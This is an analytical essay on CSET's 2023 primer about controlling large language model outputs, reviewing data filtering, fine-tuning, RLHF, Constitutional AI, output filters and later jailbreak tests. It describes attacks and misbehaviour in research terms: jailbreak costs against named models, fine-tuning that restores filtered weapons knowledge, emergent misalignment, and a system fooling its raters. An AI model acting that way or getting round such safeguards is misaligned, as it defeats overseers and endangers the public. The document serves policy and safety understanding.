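# CSET's 2023 primer on controlling large language model outputs

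## The primer and its argument

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs: A Primer* (2023), by Jessica Ji, Josh A. Goldstein and Andrew J. Lohn, is an issue brief on how developers try to control the text that large language models produce. Developers train a large language model (LLM) on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark. The model can therefore generate text. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published the brief in December 2023. It has twelve pages of text and 45 endnotes, and it contains no new experiments or policy recommendations. It is meant to explain to policymakers what techniques are available and why none of them works perfectly.

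### Authors and setting

CSET belongs to Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and studies the security side of new technologies. It opened in 2019 with seed money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that is still by far its largest donor, having given over $100 million. CSET's annual report for the year of the primer lists 63 full-time staff, more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies (CSET, 2023). The primer suits this work of briefing and testifying, and a one-page version, CSET's *Summary of “Controlling Large Language Models: A Primer”*, gives the same argument.

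Ji was a research analyst in CSET's CyberAI Project, which works on AI and cybersecurity. She had previously been a software engineer at Expedia Group, according to CSET, and has degrees in computer science and security studies. Goldstein is a political scientist by training, and CSET's *Josh A. Goldstein* page describes his research on covert influence operations and the malicious use of new technologies. Lohn has a doctorate in electrical engineering and led research on cybersecurity and AI at the RAND Corporation. CSET's *CyberAI* page still lists all three as staff in 2026, and Lohn now leads the project.

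Lohn's disclosures matter most. While the primer was in preparation, he was paid to help red-team Meta's and OpenAI's language models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them fail. He also served as Director for Emerging Technology on the National Security Council staff in 2023 and 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026). The primer's author note says that he worked on it before that job began and that the views are personal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him among its outside red teamers and states that taking part was not an endorsement of the company's plans. The primer cites that report twice, once on people's overreliance on LLMs and once on dangerous instructions. Both citations support statements about risk, and neither is used as evidence that a safeguard works. The payments are worth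 knowing about, but it is hard to find a place where they softened the argument.

The primer came out during a busy few weeks for AI policy. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general model that could seriously threaten security or public health, and the definition still covers models released with technical safeguards against misuse. Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met in Britain and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which names intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as sources of substantial risk. Ji and colleagues discuss neither text, but their subject bears on both, because how far governments can rely on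 developers' safeguards depends on how well those safeguards work.

President Donald Trump rescinded the American order on January 20, 2025. In June 2026 he signed a new one, which asks developers of advanced models to let the government examine new systems for 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The emphasis has moved from safety towards cybersecurity.

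### How a language model is built

Ji and colleagues describe LLMs as "complex probability-calculating machines". Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model so that those probabilities fit a broad dataset. In the usual formulation, the penalty at each position is

−log p(actual next token | text so far)

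and training lowers the average penalty over the whole dataset. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who went over much of the same ground in July 2026 in CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, uses the line "to be or not to" as an example. If the model gives "be" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it expects "the" and gives "be" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) so that "be" becomes more likely next time.

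To write an answer, the system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Pre-training does not reward truth as such, so a falsehood that is common in the data can receive a smaller penalty than a rare fact. This is why, according to the primer, models have no built-in way to check whether an output is correct, useful or harmful.

That description fits a bare model better than a 2026 product. Many systems now search the web or run code before they answer, and a system with a calculator does arithmetic more reliably than one that only predicts digits. The problem is smaller now, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems.

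The primer divides development into three steps.

Pre-training comes first, on text that developers mostly collect from the open internet. Ji and colleagues put the quantity often at hundreds of terabytes, so large that even the developers do not fully know what is in it. Outsiders know less, since companies seldom disclose the composition of their datasets. The cost for the most advanced models of 2023 ran to thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. (Pre-training now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, by Bengio and colleagues' account.)

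Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, more specialised datasets, usually in several rounds with tests in between. They may do this to make the model better at a subject or to change how it behaves towards users.

The next stage is deployment, when a company can offer the model through a chatbot or let other firms' software send it requests without handing over the model itself. It can also release the model for anyone to download, and other people can then continue fine-tuning it.

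This sequence still holds, though Bengio and colleagues divide the process into six stages, with separate ones for collecting data, connecting models to other software, and monitoring and updating models after release. They also find that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work after pre-training. The primer does not cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that rewards a model for answers that a developer can check, as in mathematics or code.

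### Reasons for control, and four ways to attempt it

The first reason Ji and colleagues give for controlling outputs is that LLMs can produce inaccurate information. People had already cited LLMs as if they were reference works, including a lawyer whose use of ChatGPT was reported in the *New York Times*. False health advice may hurt someone who acts on it, and false claims about a political candidate can reduce support for that candidate. Ji and colleagues expect this risk to grow as people use the models more.

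Text can also do harm without being false. Models may produce biased or toxic text about race, gender or religion, and researchers have traced some of this to the training data. Removing the offending data is not simple, because keyword filters can also discard a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

The remaining worry is malicious use, where somebody wants the harmful output. The primer's examples include scams, hacking, disinformation and instructions for a bomb or a biological weapon. For weapons, the primer says researchers still have to work out how much a model adds to what a person could already find on Google. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

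A technique that helps with one of these problems may do little for another. A refusal can stop a request for bomb instructions, but it doesn't help a person who asks an ordinary medical question and gets a confident, wrong reply.

The four groups of techniques follow the order of development.

- **Editing pre-training data.** Developers can remove chosen material before the model learns from it, which is data filtering, or add examples of the text they want. Ji and colleagues think this suits small, specialised models better than large general ones, where the effects are hard to predict and overall performance may fall.
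- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Here developers train the pre-trained model further on a smaller set of examples of the wanted output. The method is powerful where good examples exist, and for some behaviours they do not.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI.** In RLHF, people rank a model's outputs, and developers use the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any text a number estimating how much people would prefer it. They then train the LLM to score well. Human labour is expensive, and a model can learn to earn a high score without giving people what they want. Constitutional AI, from the company Anthropic, replaces some of the human ratings: a model critiques, revises and ranks outputs by a list of written principles.
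- **Prompt and output controls.** An input filter screens the user's prompt before the model sees it, and an output filter screens the answer before the user does. Developers may also have another model rewrite the prompt, and they rely on human moderators and user reports for what gets through. Jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse, can defeat these controls.

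Data editing and both kinds of fine-tuning change the model itself, but filters do not, so they protect only people who use the model through a service that runs them. This explains much of the primer's concern about models that anyone can download.

All four groups remain in use, but CSET's list of what shapes a model's behaviour has grown. Shea-Blymyer includes three things the primer doesn't cover, which are the system prompt (hidden instructions from the developer on how the model should behave), the rule for choosing among likely tokens, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. The omission of agent software is now the most serious, because a filter built to catch bad text is poorly suited to stopping an agent from making a bad purchase or deleting a file.

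### What policymakers are meant to take from it

Ji and colleagues set out to correct two beliefs. One is that a developer can easily steer a model by editing its training data. The belief has some basis, because a model that has never seen a word is very unlikely to write it. But whether a passage is harmful usually depends on its meaning and context, not on single words, and with so much data nobody can predict what else will change when a developer removes some of it.

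The other belief is that developers can gain "perfect control" of a model simply by "tweaking its inputs". The primer does not specify whether inputs here means prompts, training data or both. It also names nobody who holds either belief, so a reader cannot tell how common the mistakes were among policymakers. The claim of perfect control is also easy to argue against. A legislator could grant that perfection is impossible and still want to know whether a given safeguard stops half of the bad outputs or nearly all of them.

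The primer treats success in controlling a model as a matter of degree, which depends on how often the model produces undesirable text and how determined the user is to get it. A service that gives ten million answers a day, with only one in 100,000 harmful, still gives 100 harmful answers daily. A law forbidding any harmful answer would be impossible to meet, whereas an inspector could at least measure compliance with a limit on the rate. But the average rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to what a patient attacker can obtain. For weapons instructions, where one success may be enough, it is more useful to measure how much effort an attacker needs.

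In a footnote, the primer distinguishes controlling outputs from AI alignment. Controlling outputs can mean aligning a model with its developer's policies, while alignment research has the broader aim of making AI systems behave in ways that correspond to human values or intentions. A model that follows its developer's policy exactly can still conflict with those values if the policy is bad. An output filter can also keep harmful text from users without making the model less likely to write it. Evidence about the primer's techniques is therefore only partly evidence about alignment, and the primer claims no more than that.

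Their conclusions come down to six claims.

1. Every technique is imperfect. Developers almost always use several together, and some undesirable outputs still get through.
2. Control is blunt. Today's methods are "more like sledgehammers than scalpels", so an attempt to prevent one kind of output is likely to have side effects. A model that must avoid violence might, for example, be unable to describe the plot of an R-rated film.
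3. People disagree, with reason, about whether a given output is harmful, and the answer may change with the setting in which the model is used.
4. Safeguards lag behind capabilities. Researchers are still developing and testing controls while the models improve, and users keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Open models spread safeguards unevenly. An open model is one that anyone can download and modify, and a private model is one that people can reach only through its owner's service. Those who modify an open model may weaken its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to.
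6. Outsiders cannot judge how well the methods work on the leading models, because companies publish little about it and data on how people use the models is scarce.

Ji and colleagues do not conclude that private models are safer than open ones. The most capable private models may need stronger controls than anyone has yet built, and open models let researchers outside the companies study the problem.

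The claims also differ in how easily they could be proved wrong. The claim that a technique is imperfect is hard to refute, because a single failure confirms it. The claim that a technique is blunt is stronger, and an experimenter can test it by suppressing one behaviour and measuring what else changes. No experiment can settle what people ought to count as harmful, although a survey can show how much they disagree.

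If outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work on the leading models, then the authors, who are mostly outsiders themselves, cannot know how blunt those controls are. They have to reason from published work on other models. The primer partly concedes this when it says that open models give useful data but may be smaller and less capable than the best private ones.

### The sources behind the claims

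The 45 endnotes vary widely in kind. Some cite several works, so the count below puts each note under its main kind.

| Kind of source | Notes | What the authors use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research reporting experiments | 19 | Effects of filtering, fine-tuning and human feedback; bias; jailbreaks; misuse |
| Other research, such as risk taxonomies, literature surveys and studies of datasets | 7 | Kinds of harm, contents of training data, economic effects |
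| Documents from companies and model developers | 10 | Descriptions of products, methods and released models |
| Journalism and magazine essays | 8 | Training costs, data labelling, content moderation, misuse by a lawyer |
| Social media post | 1 | An example of a blunt control |

Experiments and company documents are less distinct than the table suggests. OpenAI researchers wrote the paper on RLHF that the primer cites, and Anthropic researchers wrote the one on Constitutional AI. Both groups measured a method used to train models that their employer sells. That does not make the measurements wrong, but much of the primer's information about the leading models came from the companies that made them.

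The primer's claims are also unevenly supported. The only note in the paragraph with the sledgehammer line cites a February 2023 post on X by the programmer Andreas Kling, who complained that Microsoft's Bing Chat kept removing its own answers. One user's complaint can show that this happened, but not how often or whether other systems did the same. Better support comes earlier in the primer, from an experiment by Helen Ngo and colleagues in which filtering the training data made one model less likely to generate harmful text but worse at standard tests. The statements that safeguards lag behind and that outsiders lack information have no notes where they appear in the conclusion. They were reasonable claims for well-placed observers to make in 2023, but readers have to take them on trust.

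A survey of this sort can reliably establish what the techniques are and how they are supposed to work. It can also establish that each has failed somewhere, since one documented case is enough to show that. It cannot rank them, because the experiments it draws on used different models, datasets and measures of harm. The primer also contains no measurement of all four techniques working together in one product, which is how it says developers use them. It gives no criteria for choosing its sources, so a reader cannot tell whether it omits experiments with more favourable results. The newest works in its notes date from October 2023.

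## Experiments on training methods

Researchers can test the primer's first three groups of techniques by comparing a model trained with a technique to one trained without it. Ji and colleagues cite several such experiments, but some don't fully support the conclusions they draw from them. Newer experiments have also made the primer's account of removing dangerous knowledge outdated.

### Editing pre-training data

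The primer's main evidence that data filtering has a cost comes from the AI company Cohere. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wanted to find hateful documents that a list of banned words would miss. They wrote short "trigger phrases" expressing the racist or nationalist views they wanted to remove. For every document in 366 gigabytes of web text, they then had a language model calculate

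p(trigger phrase | start of the document)

If the phrase is a likely continuation of a document, the document probably expresses similar views. The researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold or contained words on a blocklist, and kept 96.3% of the data.

As the primer reports, models trained on the remaining text produced output that an automatic tool rated less toxic, but they did worse on two standard tests of text prediction. Ji and colleagues don't mention that Ngo and colleagues called this drop in performance marginal, or that the models had only 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3.

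The filter also flagged mostly harmless documents. Eleven people checked a sample of the documents proposed for removal and judged 9.43% to be harmful and 83.16% to be harmless. Another 5.86% discussed hateful views or argued against them.

Ngo and colleagues suspected that the tests partly caused the lower scores, because 2.3% of the examples in one test contained blocklisted words. In a follow-up with even smaller models and only the blocklist as a filter, they removed such examples from the tests. The model trained on unfiltered data still scored higher, so filtering probably did reduce performance, at least when done with the blocklist.

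In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the same datasets, and found that heavier filtering of toxic text did more harm to question-answering. Removing the most toxic 2% of one dataset barely changed average scores (+0.2%). Removing 14% lowered them by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered them by 2.7%, though some of this decline may come from having less text. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxic text. A filter that kept only "high-quality" text improved the question-answering scores but made the models more toxic. These results are good evidence for the primer's claim that the effects of editing data are hard to predict.

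Both teams were trying to remove offensive language. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead removed specialised biology that might help someone make a weapon, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. Their filter flags documents that contain two or more suspicious terms, and a small text classifier can then clear the harmless ones. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training documents.

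The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of O'Brien and colleagues' test, where the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers found no drop in scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and ability.

Anyone with a copy of a model can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of such training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after pre-training withstood. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips, so a determined group could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder for attackers to obtain than computing time. Filtering also does little when a model gets the information another way. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer.

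Anthropic published a more modest result in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

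(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

At that setting, the models' harmless abilities did not drop significantly, although stricter filtering made them somewhat worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Here too, the results were hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues added the classifier that had done best on synthetic test documents, the filter got worse and the weapons score rose slightly.

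Narrow filtering of dangerous knowledge therefore avoids the drawback the primer describes, as far as standard tests can show. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing this much text may affect a model in ways the tests miss.

Filtering out toxic text has had different results. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that did this and then gave their models safety training. Those models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models that had seen the toxic text. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering can remove a scientific fact because it appears in a small set of documents, whereas being rude, or being willing to help with a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results for both scientific facts and toxicity.

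Ji and colleagues expected developers of large models to rely mostly on methods other than filtering training data. Some developers now filter too. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open model, in which the company reports filtering the pre-training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Outsiders still cannot judge how well this works because, according to O'Brien and colleagues, no leading developer that mentions such filtering says precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result.

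### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pre-training on a smaller set of chosen examples, making similar answers more probable. The primer's main example is instruction tuning, which makes a model better at following requests in ordinary language. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence. They trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters on some types of task and tested it on others. With no worked examples in the prompt, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on the same tasks without the instructions worked much less well.

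The experiment supports the primer's claim that fine-tuning can make models more useful. It provides little evidence about preventing harmful output, which Wei and colleagues were not trying to do.

The primer's claim that fine-tuning can compensate for inherited bias relies on *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), in which Wang and Russakovsky studied image classifiers. In one experiment, they started with a model trained to tell men from women and fine-tuned it to recognise features such as earrings in photographs of celebrities. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the model detected a feature that was not there. Changing the mix of fine-tuning images could cut the bias almost in half without making the model less accurate.

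The primer doesn't mention that Wang and Russakovsky's experiment used images, though its example is a dataset with pictures only of male doctors. An image classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, whereas a language model can express a bias in any sentence it writes, and there may be no simple proportion in the data to adjust. The experiment doesn't test the claim for LLMs, but the claim is plausible, since Wang and Russakovsky mention language research in which fine-tuning data mattered more for bias than pre-training data.

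Fine-tuning can also change far more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same in both versions, so the model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would write it.

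Emergent misalignment may be easier to repair than to predict. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored normal behaviour in misaligned models by training them on a few hundred harmless examples.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and RLHF takes advantage of this. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons.

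From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If the contractor chose A, the training penalty is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor chose B, the penalty is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes A's score down relative to B's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would lead to the same prediction.

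In the final step, the LLM writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. With too much of this training, the model can drift towards text that scores well but isn't good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. It was not significantly better on two tests of bias. This is a reason for caution about the primer's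 claim that fine-tuning can correct bias, although this training was not designed specifically to reduce bias.

The training also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some ordinary pre-training into the final step, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so in roughly a quarter of comparisons the reward model had no shared preference to learn.

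The primer warns that a poorly designed feedback process can teach a model to collect positive feedback without giving users what they want. It cites Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) for this, but their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, examines what can go wrong even when the feedback is correct.

One example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten correct examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the computer asks for each value and then calculates the answer. When the researchers gave Gopher the sum 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it tended to ask what 6 was. The ten examples fitted the rules "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well.

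*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal misspecification" for the problem in the primer and "goal misgeneralisation" for the one Shah and colleagues describe. A developer can correct misspecification by changing what the feedback rewards, but misgeneralisation calls for more varied training. One agent that Shah and colleagues trained in short games, where monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained in longer games did not.

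Shah and colleagues also list InstructGPT as a case of misgeneralisation because it gave informative answers even when they were harmful. This case is harder to classify because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, so the feedback itself may have rewarded such answers.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is a better source for the primer's warning. Casper and colleagues separate problems that better practice could solve from limits that would remain in any form of RLHF. They think developers can address careless rating, but they consider people's poor judgment of difficult work a fundamental limit. In one experiment they cite, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

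Raters may also reward behaviour that only looks successful. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. It instead learned to move into the raters' line of sight, which looked the same to them as grasping. The primer focuses on the time and cost of human labour, but making that labour free would not have prevented this error.

### Constitutional AI and written principles

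*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that keeps most of RLHF but changes where some of the judgements come from.

1. They took a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.
2. They showed the model a principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and asked it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt.
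3. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, together with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
4. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a principle.
5. They combined these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

The primer states that Constitutional AI "does not rely on human labels or annotations" to encode human preferences. This is true only of preferences about harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons by an AI model and 135,296 by people, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons. The helpful model used in the first step had also learned from human ratings. The primer is more accurate a few lines later, where it states that Constitutional AI needs far fewer human labels.

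Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than RLHF models that were about equally helpful, and the models hardly ever dodged a question. But too much training made them preachy, and some responded to most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

In 2023 Ji and colleagues wrote that RLHF still seemed to be the industry standard. Written principles have since become more prominent at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose methods the primer describes. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduces a document used in training that replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. In *An updated Model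 Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company adds that it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

These documents are not evidence that companies have stopped using RLHF, because a set of principles doesn't show how many human ratings a company still buys. But the documents make it harder to treat RLHF and written principles as rival methods, and Bai and colleagues had combined the two from the start.

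### Precision and model size

The primer's sledgehammer comparison now looks too harsh for at least one technique. The experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens, whereas earlier work had removed whole documents. This was an inexpensive way to change what the models could do. It did not harm their alignment, and it worked even when some labels were wrong. Data filtering has become a fairly precise tool for specialised knowledge. Attempts to change a model's general behaviour show much less sign of this precision, as the results with insecure code suggest.

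It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. The main experiments by Ngo, Longpre, O'Brien and their respective colleagues used models of between 355 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and effects at that size can reverse in larger models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks in models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it in models of 8 billion or fewer. The primer reports the improvement but does not mention that it depended on model size.

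Tests on small models also cannot show whether a much more capable model would make better use of dangerous information it encountered after training. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Kyle O'Brien, joint lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, warns companies against treating filtering as a robust solution for open models, since attackers can fine-tune a model on the removed material or include that material in the prompt. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

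## Evidence from released systems

Training shapes what a model tends to write, but most people use models through products that add further checks. In 2023, Ji and colleagues had few measurements of how well these checks work. Many more are available in 2026, although a good share come from companies testing their own products.

### The layers around a model

These controls may apply to a chatbot request in this order: an input filter, a second model that rewrites the prompt, the chatbot's own refusal, an output filter, and monitoring and user reports. Monitoring usually comes too late to stop a harmful answer, but it lets the company close an account or repair a filter afterward.

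Prompt rewriting has the weakest evidence. The primer suggests that it may give some protection against jailbreaks, but its only source is OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, an image generator. The card is evidence that OpenAI used rewriting, but not that rewriting protects a chatbot. Rewording a description of a picture may make little difference to the user, but a programmer asking about a particular line of code needs an answer about that line.

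In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, listed the layers of safeguards that leading developers now use. His list leaves out rewriting but adds monitors that read a model's written reasoning before it answers. Gleave would choose these monitors if he could have only one layer.

### Toxicity filters and the people who label text

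The primer relies on *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) for its evidence on output filters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, and the filter passed on the first one that a classifier rated as clearly non-toxic, or the least toxic if none qualified. The researchers drew 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with a separate automatic tool. With the filter, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among the 25 fell from 44% to 5% for harmless prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones.

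People who read samples agreed that the methods reduced toxicity. But after the strongest measures, most of the texts that the tool still rated very toxic seemed harmless to these readers. For one model trained only on heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the texts that the tool rated toxic contained the word "gay".

Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering made the model worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and tweets in African-American English. This result comes from filtering the training data. For the output filter, the same measure showed little difference between groups, but it could hardly have shown one. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of what the model writes, the average penalty per token on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than

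−(1/n) ln ε

For a 100-token text and a filter that accepts one text in four, the limit is about 0.014, compared with an average penalty of about 2.4 for the unfiltered model. A filter could therefore block every mention of actresses and barely change the score.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, independently reached a similar result and traced it to accidental patterns in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers. If a word often appears in abusive comments, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. An output filter built on such a classifier would have the same fault.

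People also have to read abusive text to label it. Ji and colleagues write that this work often harms workers' mental health, and cite a 2023 *Time* investigation of Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Welbl's team let its annotators mix the task with other work or drop it, and some dropped it. Newer filters can learn largely from examples written by a language model, which should reduce the burden on annotators.

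### A hypothetical calculation

Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that a model answers 5% of harmful requests, and that an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of what they should catch. If the failures are independent, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

A million harmful requests would produce 500 harmful answers if the failures were independent, which is an optimistic assumption. If the output filter misses half of what the input filter missed, the share rises to 0.25%, or 2,500 answers. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, one of them adds no protection and 5,000 harmful answers get through.

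Control is a "matter of degree" in that each layer lowers the rate at which attempts succeed but doesn't bring it to zero, and a patient user can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The "sledgehammer" problem is that filters also block harmless requests. If they stopped 1% of a billion harmless requests, they would block ten million. Even if the same traffic contained a million harmful requests and the filters caught all of them, ten out of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless. A stricter setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

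Researchers disagree about the extent to which real layers of defence fail together. Gleave warns that activation probes, which are low-compute classifiers that read the model's internal state, may fail at the same time as other defences that depend on that state. Anthropic's researchers report that probes and separate classifiers pick up different signals, and that the two combined can be stronger than either alone.

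### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the best documented for a commercial chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output filters meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are trained on harmful and harmless examples that a language model writes from a list of rules. The output filter reassesses the answer with each new token, so it can stop the answer partway.

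Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a subject. A fault in the software connecting the filter to the model caused one apparent success. The early version also refused too many ordinary requests.

In automated tests, a model protected by an improved version of the filters refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without filters. The improved filters increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

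A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers had found four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design, after 27 hours on average. The new design assesses each answer together with its prompt and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. It also used about 40 times less compute than the team's first prototype, which had used 50% more than the 2025 system. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

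A filter that disturbs only one exchange in 2,000 is fairly selective, but these figures cover a single subject and come from Anthropic's own staff. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks against a later prototype.

### Tests across companies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But the expert effort needed to find them rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

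Davies also found that a model's general capability only weakly predicts its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, or less than a tenth of the variation). This complicates the primer's claim that safeguards lag behind capabilities. More capable models are not automatically safer, but a developer that works on safeguards can improve them quickly. That work has also been uneven, with attacks taking about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content.

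In July 2026 FAR.AI compared four leading private models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It combined known techniques into a large set of attacks and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

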